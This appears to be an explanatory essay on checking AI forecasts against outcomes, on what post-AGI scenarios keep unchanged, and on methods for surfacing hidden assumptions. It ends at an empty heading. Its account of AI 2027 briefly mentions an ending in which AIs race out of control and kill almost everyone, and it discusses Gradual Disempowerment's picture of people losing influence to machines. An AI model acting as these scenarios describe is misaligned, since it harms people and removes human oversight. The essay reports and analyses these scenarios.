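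## Forecasts about AI that can already be checked

Many forecasts about AI depend on the same belief about how machines will gain an ability, or how fast, so they fail together when that belief is wrong. From the 1950s to the 1980s, forecasters mostly expected AI too soon. Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers predicted that some achievements in mathematics would come more than twenty years later than they did.

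### Rules written by hand

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and, unless the rules barred it from competing, become world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years late, but the match was not for the title, which is open only to people. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

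Simon and Newell, like most of their colleagues, assumed that people could write down the rules of intelligent behaviour for a computer to follow. This more or less worked for chess. Programmers and chess players wrote and tuned the rules by which Deep Blue evaluated a position, and special chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second. Simon and Newell's technical mistake about chess was mainly in how quickly they expected progress.

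An early forecast for machine translation relied on a method that failed. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought machine translation might be a reality in some important fields within three to five years. Twelve years later, an American government committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. The systems that eventually worked well learned from millions of existing translations.

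The Cyc project, begun in 1984, tested whether programmers just needed to write more rules. People entered facts about everyday life by hand, eventually millions of them, but the project never led to a machine with general common sense. Japan's government spent the decade from 1982 developing computers designed for logical reasoning, but did not get the machines its planners had described, which would converse and translate.

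### Dates from AI researchers

Later surveys of AI researchers mostly asked when a machine would be able to do something, whatever the method. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 in October 2023. The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance of success at 50%.

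| Milestone | Survey | Even chance by | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2016 | 2024 | About 2023, for widely used languages |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | About 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | About 2050 | 2025 |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2023 | 2045 | Partly, by 2026 |
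| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 |

The forecasts for language were close, but those for mathematics were 24 or 25 years too late. A forecast that gives an even chance by 2050 allows for an earlier date, so one milestone reached early would be weak evidence of a mistake. Several milestones reached early in mathematics suggest that researchers misjudged how quickly systems trained on text would learn to reason.

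The researchers' dates for *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, can't be checked yet, but they have moved a lot. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used an easier definition in 2012 and 2013 and got a median of 2040. The 2016 survey gave 2061. When Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, resurveyed some of the same people in 2019, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The published version of the later work, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), gives 2060 for a survey in the summer of 2022 and 2047 for one in October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. Researchers seem to have assumed that the recent pace would continue, and then brought the date forward by 13 years when it didn't.

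### The mathematics olympiad

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks. Some were experts in the subjects covered, and others were *superforecasters*, people with strong records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

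One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to this and to the scores that language models achieved on three standard tests:

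| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The same improvement in language models produced all four outcomes, so it is fairer to say that the forecasters made one large mistake about pace rather than four. Multiplying their probabilities for the four outcomes gives a joint chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and about 1 in 500 for the experts, but this calculation wrongly treats the outcomes as independent.

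The forecasters may also have expected the wrong method. The best-known plan for an olympiad gold medal, the IMO Grand Challenge, called for proofs in a formal language that a computer could check. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems by writing proofs in ordinary English.

The same people expected too much progress in green technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology. For 2024, the experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.60 and 0.32 million. A company can raise a test score by training a new model, but cheaper hydrogen requires factories, cheap electricity and customers.

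### The same forecasts at a later date

Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 researcher survey in March 2023 and judged that ten milestones had been reached, compared with the nine the researchers had expected by then. The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long or to happen 1.5 times as fast, so as of early 2023 their timelines seemed neither too slow nor too fast.

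However, a check after seven years can hardly penalise a forecast for 2050. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten hard milestones a 1% chance by 2023 and a 5% chance by 2026. If none happens by 2023, the Brier score is 0.0001, which is nearly perfect. If three happen by 2026, the score for that year is

(3 × 0.95² + 7 × 0.05²)/10 ≈ 0.27,

which is worse than always answering 50%. The forecaster's opinion hasn't changed, and only the date of the audit is different.

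In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, known as the Millennium Prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, November 2025) reported that the median forecast among 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. Live Science, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), reports that OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

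The 2023 researchers gave even odds that AI would solve a problem of this kind by 2050, though their question required a solution "without more input from humans". The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. The dispute could affect whether a strict judge counts the solution for the 2023 question, but not for the 2025 one, which allowed human help.

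At least one failed forecast was closer to the date of the Navier–Stokes solution than the researchers' forecast was. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored forecasts, correctly marks as false a prediction that Aidan McLau made with 60% confidence, that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The solution came about eight months after McLau's deadline and about 24 years before the researchers' date.

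By 2025 some forecasters close to the field had raised their expectations, and a few predicted faster progress than occurred. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the best score was only 74.5%. Both sets of 2025 forecasts looked about a year ahead or less, so they are a weak test of assumptions about progress over decades.

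### What Japan's experts asked about

Kishimoto and Tomizawa, in 岸本 and 富澤 (2025), *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, searched Japan's expert surveys for topics that mentioned "AI" or the Japanese term for it. They found 122, none of them from before 1987:

| Survey | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 13 | 14 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 29 | 44 |

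The number of topics that name AI tracks the field's popularity, with a delay because panels choose their topics a few years before publication. The 2010 survey looked ahead about thirty years and had no topic that named AI, although the breakthrough in image recognition came only two years later. The panels apparently assumed that a field out of favour would remain unimportant. Wording may explain part of the pattern, since a search for "AI" would miss a topic that mentioned only robots or automatic translation.

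Most of the recovery came before ChatGPT, but the topics changed afterwards. Older topics included chips joined to living cells and workstations that would do a secretary's job. The 2025 survey asked about stopping disinformation and about AI that would create jobs and halve working hours, which scored 86 out of 100 for importance. The lowest-scoring of the 122 topics, at 30, was a 1987 idea for a home AI that would advise on matters such as relations between parents and children. Tetlock and Karger's figures imply that about 6% of American adults already used AI for daily companionship in 2025. The experts of 1987 may have underestimated how willing people would be to discuss private matters with a machine. The analysis does not compare the topics' forecast dates with events, so it is evidence of what experts noticed, not of how accurate their forecasts were.

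### Able to do a job, and allowed to do it

Respondents to the researcher surveys were told to "think feasibility, not adoption", so even perfectly accurate forecasts would be evidence only about what machines can do, not about how widely they are used. Many respondents may have found the two hard to separate. In 2023 they gave 2047 as the date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation, which is nearly the same thing. Grace and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that some people took the second question to be about actual use.

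In 2016, researchers gave an even chance that AI would be able to drive a truck as well as a person by 2027. The American company Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas in 2025. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the trucks' manufacturer, although Aurora said this was unnecessary. The forecast about AI's ability may prove nearly right, but almost all trucks still have drivers.

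The *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), written for the telephone company British Telecom, mixed forecasts of what technology could do with forecasts of legal and social changes. EUISS says the timeline put AI in parliament by 2015, but the timeline itself gives 2016 to 2020, as does a list at Elon University. Neild and Pearson added that they were "just saying they are possible", so a strict audit would exclude all their entries.

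| Entry | BT's date | Position in late 2026 | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable translator for simple conversation | 2008–2012 | Arrived about on time, as a phone app | None |
| AI passes A level, the English school-leaving exam | 2011–2015 | Models have been able to pass since about 2023 | Technical (pace) |
| Machines write most software | 2013–2017 | AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies | Technical (pace) |
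| AI gains a degree | 2013–2017 | Models can pass many of the exams, but universities enrol people | Technical, then institutional |
| AI member of parliament | 2016–2020 | None | Institutional |
| AI entities get the vote | 2020s | None so far | Institutional |

Most of these abilities arrived several years late. The changes in legal standing have not happened, although by 2026 AI could do much of a legislator's paperwork. Neild and Pearson assumed that the institutions of 2005, with their exams, degrees and elected members, would remain and would admit machines once the machines were clever enough. British law requires a member of parliament to be an adult citizen of Britain, Ireland or a Commonwealth country. The nearest case is probably in Albania, where the prime minister named a software assistant called Diella as a minister in 2025 but remained responsible for it.

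The timeline also lists possible shocks, based on an idea by the futurist John Petersen. One is a nuclear civil war between "Soviet States", dated 2005, fourteen years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Translation without a translator

In the late 2010s, EUISS reviewed other people's failed predictions and listed machine translation among them. In the same review, it wrongly predicted that translation "will always require input from a human translator", arguing that computers lack cultural awareness, humour, context and creativity.

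Taken literally, this was false when EUISS published it, since people were already using free online services to read foreign web pages without a translator. EUISS presumably meant translation of professional quality. By late 2026, language models can use context, explain a joke and offer several versions of it, and for most ordinary texts in widely spoken languages a reader can use the result without a translator's help. EUISS had made the mistaken technical assumption that the weaknesses of the systems it knew were permanent limits of computers.

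However, people still translate, often for reasons EUISS did not give. Courts and immigration offices commonly require a named person to certify a translation and take responsibility for mistakes. Publishers may want a literary translator's own style, and models have less text to learn from in many smaller languages. The certification requirement is institutional and could remain after the technical reasons have gone.

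Translators can lose work before machines translate as well as they do, because a client may accept a rougher text at a much lower price. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in January 2024, 36% of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI.

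## What scenarios of society after AGI leave unchanged

Readers can check which parts of today's world a scenario of society after AGI keeps, and whether it gives reasons for keeping them, before the scenario's date arrives and they can judge its accuracy. Economists who write about AGI often assume that property, states and families stay as they are, and work out what would follow if machines could do all the work. Critics reply that these institutions serve people partly because they depend on human labour, so anyone who removes the need for that labour has to reconsider the institutions too.

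### Five accounts of the future

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up AI research. By January 2027 its systems can triple the pace at which it improves its methods, and during that year they come to outperform people at every task. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain slows down and keeps control of its systems. In the other, it races against China and the AIs kill almost everyone. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Lifland thinks specific statements are worth making even when each is unlikely, though vaguer ones are more likely to be true.

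Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) describes a less abrupt change. Most competent organisations stop hiring technical staff around 2028, but people still make the strategic decisions in companies and governments in the early 2030s. The blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted on the wiki page *L Rudolf L*, called this an "extremely slow takeoff". Laine told readers that AI in the story keeps getting more intelligent, but people stop noticing because a lack of intelligence no longer delays anything.

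Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that, until now, the rich could not keep growing richer relative to everyone else just by accumulating capital, because extra machines are worth little without people to operate them. For example, if capital doubles from 100 to 200 and its yearly return falls from 5% to 2%, its owners' total income falls from 5 to 4, while wages rise. If robots can operate the machines, the return need not fall, and the owners' income can double. Almost all income would then eventually go to the owners of capital, and those who save most would grow steadily richer relative to the rest.

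In Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), human workers are replaced by "ems", computer emulations made by scanning human brains. Because anyone can copy ems cheaply, competition pushes their wages down to roughly the cost of running them. Ems still have jobs, employers, property and love affairs. The essay *Futurists have their heads in the clouds* quotes Hanson's expectation that ems will make up most of civilization "roughly within a century" and calls it a terribly bad prediction.

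*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which people end up with little influence over the economy, culture or the state, without any AI system seizing power. This happens because companies, governments and individuals each find it useful to keep handing a little more work and judgement to machines.

### What they keep

The table covers the four accounts from 2025. "Argued" means the writers give a reason for keeping or changing something, and "stated" means they include it without giving a reason. The AI 2027 column stops at January 2027 because its writers consider their forecast up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest. Laine's column also draws on replies to readers and a related essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*.

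| Feature of today's world | *AI 2027* | Laine | Trammell and Patel | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-states and their rivalry | Kept, stated | Kept, argued | Kept, stated | Kept, stated |
| Companies | Kept, stated | Kept, stated; silent from the mid-2030s | Kept, stated | Kept, stated |
| Private property and money | Kept, stated | Kept, argued | Kept, stated | Partly changed, stated |
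| Wages as most people's income | Kept, stated | Changed, argued | Changed, argued | Changed, argued |
| Elections and political freedom | Silent | Kept, argued | Kept, argued | Kept in form only, argued |
| Human consumers direct the economy | Kept, stated | Changed, argued | Kept, stated | Changed, argued |
| Family life | Silent | Kept, stated | Kept, stated | Partly changed, argued |
| Today's AI methods | Changed, argued | Changed, stated | Silent | Kept, stated |

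All four accounts keep companies and rival states, but only Laine explains why the states survive. Laine expects politicians to recognise a serious threat to their power, and points out that the United States has one government but several competing AI companies.

"Stated" and "silent" are not criticisms in themselves. A story that begins in 2025 and reaches AGI in 2027 can safely assume that the United States will still exist, but it can also leave out things that matter. For example, the passage on late 2026 in *AI 2027* describes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington but doesn't mention the congressional elections that November.

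Only Trammell and Patel pay much attention to family life, and their argument depends on it. In their future, a child's wealth depends on how much the parents have and how much they pass on. They recommend taxing large inheritances because people seem to care less about money for their heirs than about money they will spend themselves, and because about half of what people leave is money they had expected to live long enough to use. Both observations describe families today. They also mention a future in which the rich never die, which would leave few large inheritances to tax.

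### Reasons for holding institutions fixed

Economists can't calculate much if they let everything vary at once. By holding markets fixed, Restrepo (2025) can derive that when computers can do all economically valuable work, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Trammell and Patel likewise say they aim only to explore what follows from one model of inequality.

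They don't always keep to that aim. They advise readers who want their heirs to own a noticeable share of the future to start accumulating capital early, get into private AI firms and take unusual risks. That advice is useful only if property rights survive the arrival of AGI.

The historical record also supports assuming that institutions will persist, though less so over long periods. At the 1% yearly risk of failure used earlier for borders, an institution has a 98% chance of lasting two years but only a 47% chance of lasting 75. The assumption is therefore much safer in *AI 2027* than in an essay about the next century. Relying on the record is also a problem because all of it comes from times when states and firms needed human workers.

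Hanson argues for using standard social science because economics and its neighbouring fields have explained behaviour in many different societies. He thinks they are a better guide to a strange society than a writer's intuition, which may carry over even more of the present. This argument doesn't depend on any particular institution lasting, but he also gives a reason for property to survive. Workers today could rob retired people but mostly don't, because they rely on the same laws themselves, and ems (brain emulations) would have a similar reason to leave human property alone.

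This argument is strongest for ems, because they are copies of people and would presumably want pay, status and company much as people do. Hanson expected brain emulation to come before other kinds of human-level AI. So far, nobody has emulated a human brain, and the most capable systems are models trained on human writing and other data. Economists can still apply supply and demand to these systems, but they have much less reason to assume that the systems will save, compete or respect property as people do.

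### The case that institutions need workers

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two ways people keep large institutions working in their interest. People can act deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and they also have influence because institutions depend on them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output and pay has long been about 60%, so most production depends on people as both customers and workers. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the civil service, which has given governments reasons to provide schools and extend political rights.

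AI could weaken the state's dependence on its citizens in several ways at once. If machines did most of the work, taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and automated police would not refuse orders. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft new laws and explain existing ones. Using one institution to protect people from another could also backfire. A government that paid everyone an income from AI profits would make up for lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the state much more than it depended on them.

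The best evidence for this argument comes from *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less responsive to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it began producing oil in the 1970s and has remained one. A country's institutions before the money arrives therefore seem to matter. But Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so it doesn't show what would happen in the more extreme case of a state that needs almost nobody.

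Trammell and Patel accept that labour will lose its economic power but think democracy can survive. They suggest redistribution might even become easier, because a government would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings. They also suggest that people might keep political power because they could still do great damage, even if nobody needed their work. They compare this to people going to the gym to stay fit once their work no longer gave them exercise.

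This is the weakest part of Trammell and Patel's essay. In a comment below it, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author objects that biological weapons threaten people more than a state that runs on machines. A government would also have a reason to control or reduce a population that could threaten it with such weapons. Trammell and Patel do say that democracy will not survive by default, but they leave its defenders to find a better source of power.

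Laine gives a different reason for hope, that leaders may protect people because of how they see themselves. In the scenario, American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders want their civilization to continue. The Chinese Communist Party promises that at least a billion Han Chinese will always exist and be free to have children. Laine compares this to eighteenth-century Britain. According to the historian Christopher Brown, early opposition to slavery there owed more to Britons' idea of themselves as a uniquely liberal people than to concern for the enslaved.

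The British example shows that a country can give up a profitable practice for reasons other than economic need. But Parliament did not abolish slavery in most of the empire until 1833, so people whose protection depends on how the powerful see themselves may wait a long time for it. In the essay on capital, Laine also accepts much of the opposing argument, writing that AI that replaces labour will weaken society's incentives to care about people. Laine and *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore differ mainly on how far culture can make up for lost economic power.

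### Assumptions inside the economics

Kulveit developed the criticism of economists in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), which names Trammell's essay as an example. Kulveit argues that economists reduce a complicated world to a few numbers and equations. Their mathematics is usually right, but the result depends mostly on what they choose to leave out, and many of those choices are so familiar that nobody states them.

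Economic models usually treat people as the only consumers. If AI systems owned property and had goals of their own, their spending would count as consumption too, and a growing economy might do little for people. The models also take people's preferences as given. Kulveit compares people among much more capable AI systems to five-year-olds among adults, who can change what a child wants just by explaining consequences or offering new experiences. Property is often a database entry that a state enforces, so anyone who assumes secure property also assumes something about who will hold power.

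The distinction between labour and capital may also fail. Firms can buy and copy capital, while workers learn, make decisions and belong to nobody. An AI system could be copied like a machine and make decisions like a worker. This affects a standard argument that people will always have work because of *comparative advantage*. Even a lawyer who types faster than a secretary gains by hiring one, because the lawyer's hours are limited. But an AI lawyer that needs more time can run another copy of itself, so the cost of that copy limits the secretary's pay.

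Kulveit says wages could fall to a ten-thousandth of the minimum wage if AI can replace all human work as cheaply as it already replaces routine copywriting. At the American federal minimum of $7.25, that is less than a tenth of a cent an hour. Trammell and Patel think wages could be very high even when nobody needs human labour. Restrepo's result helps explain how both could be possible. The relevant cost of replacing a worker is what the computing power could earn elsewhere, so wages would be tiny if computing were abundant but could be high if it were scarce and very productive.

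To show how quickly unstated assumptions add up, Kulveit imagines an analysis that depends on ten of them, each 60% likely to be right. The chance that all ten hold is

0.6<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.6%.

Kulveit thinks the assumptions in Trammell and Patel's essay have only about a 1% chance of all holding, but does not show how to arrive at that figure. As with the ten institutions discussed earlier, the chance would be much higher if the assumptions tended to fail together.

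Forecasts of very rapid growth, or of a falling share of income for workers, seem to hold even if AI systems can be consumers or influence what people want. Other conclusions may not, so each is worth checking separately. Trammell and Patel's claim that labour will lose its share of income requires only that machines can replace workers. Their claim that today's richest families could end up owning almost everything also requires that courts enforce wills for generations and that AI systems never acquire property of their own.

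Economists may keep the usual assumptions partly because of publishing incentives. One economist who replied to Kulveit complained that reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so small changes to existing ones are much easier to publish. Specialists can also overlook the assumptions. Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally* to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do.

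### What the critics carry over

People who criticize forecasts for leaving institutions unchanged also leave some unchanged in their own scenarios. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and cautious states fall behind bolder ones. This pressure exists only while many separate firms and states compete. Kulveit suggests in a later essay that AI may blur the boundaries between firms, and that systems which can copy and merge may be hard to count as separate competitors. If so, the competitive pressure might weaken or disappear. That would not necessarily help people, since a single world government could also stop needing them.

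Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that accounts of gradual disempowerment take today's attitudes for granted. These accounts include many ways for harm to reinforce itself but hardly any for people to push back. Jedlička argues that people have historically fought over new technologies, interpreted them differently and sometimes changed their course. Expectations alone can cause upheaval. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, the belief that AGI is close could set off a political crisis before anyone builds it.

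Jedlička overstates the case in saying that these accounts describe no meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. But they give no example of a society that tried to resist and failed in this way. Their assumption that resistance would usually lose is no better supported than Laine's assumption that leaders would keep their principles.

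### Organizations and the speed of change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. Their paper, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, rejects two opposite views. They say many heads of AI companies believe that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, while other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

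Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. They want to ask whether regulators could make trials faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations. An enthusiast might ignore the trials, and a defender of existing practice might only point them out. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions provide stability but also need serious reform, so they shouldn't be counted among those who expect institutions to stay the same.

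Their position goes further than the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet. They now plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research. They see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

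The delays that Kapoor and colleagues describe are real. For example, the manufacturer of Aurora's trucks asked for a person back in the driver's seat. But Kapoor and colleagues also carry over the assumption that the organizations now causing delays will keep the power to do so. Trammell and Patel give some reasons to doubt this. New firms can organize around AI from the start, so they have no old habits to change. If factories don't need local workers, owners can move the factories to whichever country has the weakest rules, or perhaps to international waters or space.

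Trammell and Patel's figures show how much the speed of growth matters here. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries. One country raises its taxes, and the investor puts all new profits into the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital as the high-tax one after eight or nine years. At a 100% return, this takes about seven months. A legislature that can respond in time at a 5% return might be too slow at 100%.

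Much therefore depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Laine and some readers disagree on this technical question. In Laine's scenario, robot factories are on course to cover Mars by 2055. One reader calculated that this is plausible if a factory can build another like itself in about a year, roughly as long as recent car factories took to be built and to produce their own weight in goods. But the reader expects much better technology that would let factories multiply as quickly as grass or algae. Spreading from one square mile to the whole planet takes about 26 doublings, or 26 years at one doubling a year and six months at one a week.

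Even if Kapoor and colleagues are right about the speed of change, its outcome remains open. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes slow change through existing organizations, with no sudden jump in what AI can do. Slower adoption would give people more time to reform their institutions, and Tawil (2026) argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that governments should start now, before they know whether AI will destroy, reshape or create jobs. But if institutions serve people mainly because they need human labor, slow adoption would only delay the loss of that incentive, unless the reforms created another one.

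## Ways to find the hidden assumptions in an AI forecast

Planners and intelligence analysts use several methods to find the unstated assumptions in a document. Readers can apply them to AI scenarios, including those that assume, without giving a reason, that companies and rival states will still exist. The methods are easy to learn, but nobody seems to have shown that they make long-range forecasts more accurate.

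### Assumption-based planning

Around 1990, researchers at RAND were helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been extending current trends into a most likely future, which the researchers thought unsafe in uncertain times. As Dewar, Builder and colleagues explain in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), their alternative starts from an existing plan and asks what has to be true for it to work. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the five steps with a plan for dinner on a restaurant's patio:

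1. List the assumptions. The guest is free on Friday, the patio has a table, the evening is dry and the car starts.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing* and *vulnerable*. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it. It is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose *signposts*, which are signs that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain.
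4. Take *shaping actions* to help an assumption hold, such as reserving the table.
5. Take *hedging actions* in case it fails anyway, such as arranging to borrow a neighbour's car.

A reader of someone else's forecast mainly needs the first three steps. An assumption is load-bearing if the forecast's conclusion would change without it. The reader also needs a date because, as Dewar and colleagues point out, every assumption is vulnerable if there is no time limit.

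Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find. A host may plan a seafood dinner without ever wondering whether the guest eats seafood. Dewar and colleagues suggest working backwards from the choices in a plan. An army that decides to stress attack over defence must expect a kind of war that suits attack, so a reader can ask what kind. The reader learns much less from a promise to train excellent soldiers, because no army would plan to train bad ones.

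The RAND team found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them unstated. Of the nine examples in their report, they considered only the unstated ones arguably important. They judged four assumptions vulnerable over the next 25 to 30 years, one of which was that American long-range weapons would stay effective.

If a plan has *M* vulnerable assumptions, they can fail in 2<sup>*M*</sup> − 1 different combinations, which is 15 for four assumptions and 1,023 for ten. Dewar and colleagues therefore recommend imagining one failure at a time, except where a particular combination clearly matters. Such combinations may be common in forecasts about AGI, since one technology could undermine wages, taxes and conscription together.

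### Checking and reversing assumptions

Intelligence agencies teach a shorter method, the key assumptions check, which appears in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*. The online summary *Key Assumptions Check* divides it into four steps. Analysts write down their current conclusion, then list everything that must be true for it to hold, stated or not. They ask why each item must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. Finally, they keep the items essential to the conclusion and note what would undermine them.

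The summary recommends doing this at the start of a project and again before reaching a final judgment. It is also useful when a group has worked on a subject long enough to form a fixed view. In October 2002, for example, police looking for a sniper around Washington spent weeks searching for a white van, but the two killers were driving a blue Chevrolet.

A third method is to reverse an assumption. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet suggests listing assumptions and using their opposites to generate ideas. For example, "technology helps people work together" becomes "technology makes it harder for people to work together". In an exercise from Policy Horizons Canada (2018), the Canadian government's foresight organisation, teams spend five minutes writing reversals and fifteen minutes looking for evidence for them, because a reversal needs evidence as much as the original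 assumption does.

The University of Udine's *Assumption Surfacing* adds a useful way to discard assumptions that matter little. The user compares each assumption with its opposite and deletes the pair if the choice would be much the same under both. A reader of a forecast can likewise set aside any assumption whose opposite would lead to much the same conclusion.

Most assumptions can be reversed in more than one way, so it helps to write two or three reversals of each important one. If wives stop doing most of the housework, for example, husbands or machines might do more of it, or families might leave some undone.

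### What trials have found

No published trial seems to have tested whether assumption-based planning, the key assumptions check or assumption reversal improves long-range forecasts. Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method works. They considered their own method, assumption-based planning, a success because planners found it useful.

Dewar later gave an example from late 2000, when the method's users told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume continued strong economic growth. The market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. In 1987, they had warned the Army that its proposed doctrine relied on an American lead in long-range weapons, but that assumption became more secure. The method had identified real assumptions in both cases, but two examples can't show how often its warnings are worth acting on.

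The evidence on similar techniques is limited:

- RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reviewed a small sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used such techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. But more careful analysts may have been more likely to use the techniques, and a broader range isn't necessarily more accurate. RAND called for controlled experiments.
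- Dhami et al. (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use a technique for comparing competing explanations. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent.
- Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested less than an hour of training in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments. The training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. It taught several habits at once, such as checking how often similar events had happened, so the result doesn't show whether questioning assumptions helped. The questions also covered much shorter periods than a forecast for 2045.

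The tournament result is encouraging because it shows that brief training can improve forecasts. A trial of assumption checks could use the same design, with half the forecasters chosen at random to do the check. But it would take decades to learn whether the check improved forecasts that look several decades ahead.

### Five questions for a reader

Past failures suggest some more specific questions to ask about a forecast:

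| Question | Reason for asking it |
|---|---|
| Does the forecast predict an effect as confidently as a device? | Wise found predictions of inventions more accurate than predictions of their effects |
| Does it assume demand? | Japanese judges blamed some failures, such as broadcast electronic newspapers, on little need |
| Does it fix one technical route? | Japan's experts were right about a worldwide data network but wrong that it would use ISDN |
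| Does it change one institution while keeping others that depend on it? | Kahn and Wiener imagined a weaker communist movement but kept the Soviet Union in every future |
| Does it extend a recent social trend without limit? | Kingsley Davis's extrapolation had 97% of married American women aged 25 to 44 in the labour force within fifteen years |

A forecast might say that AI will teach mathematics better than most teachers by 2035, and that schools will therefore close. This combines a claim about the technology with a claim about its effect. Schools also look after children while parents work, so the second claim needs an argument about childcare as well as teaching.

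A "yes" to any of the questions means the forecast needs an argument at that point, not that it is wrong. The questions come from known failures, so they may fit past mistakes better than future ones. Someone could test the questions by having people apply them to old forecasts whose outcomes they don't know.

### A worked example for 2045

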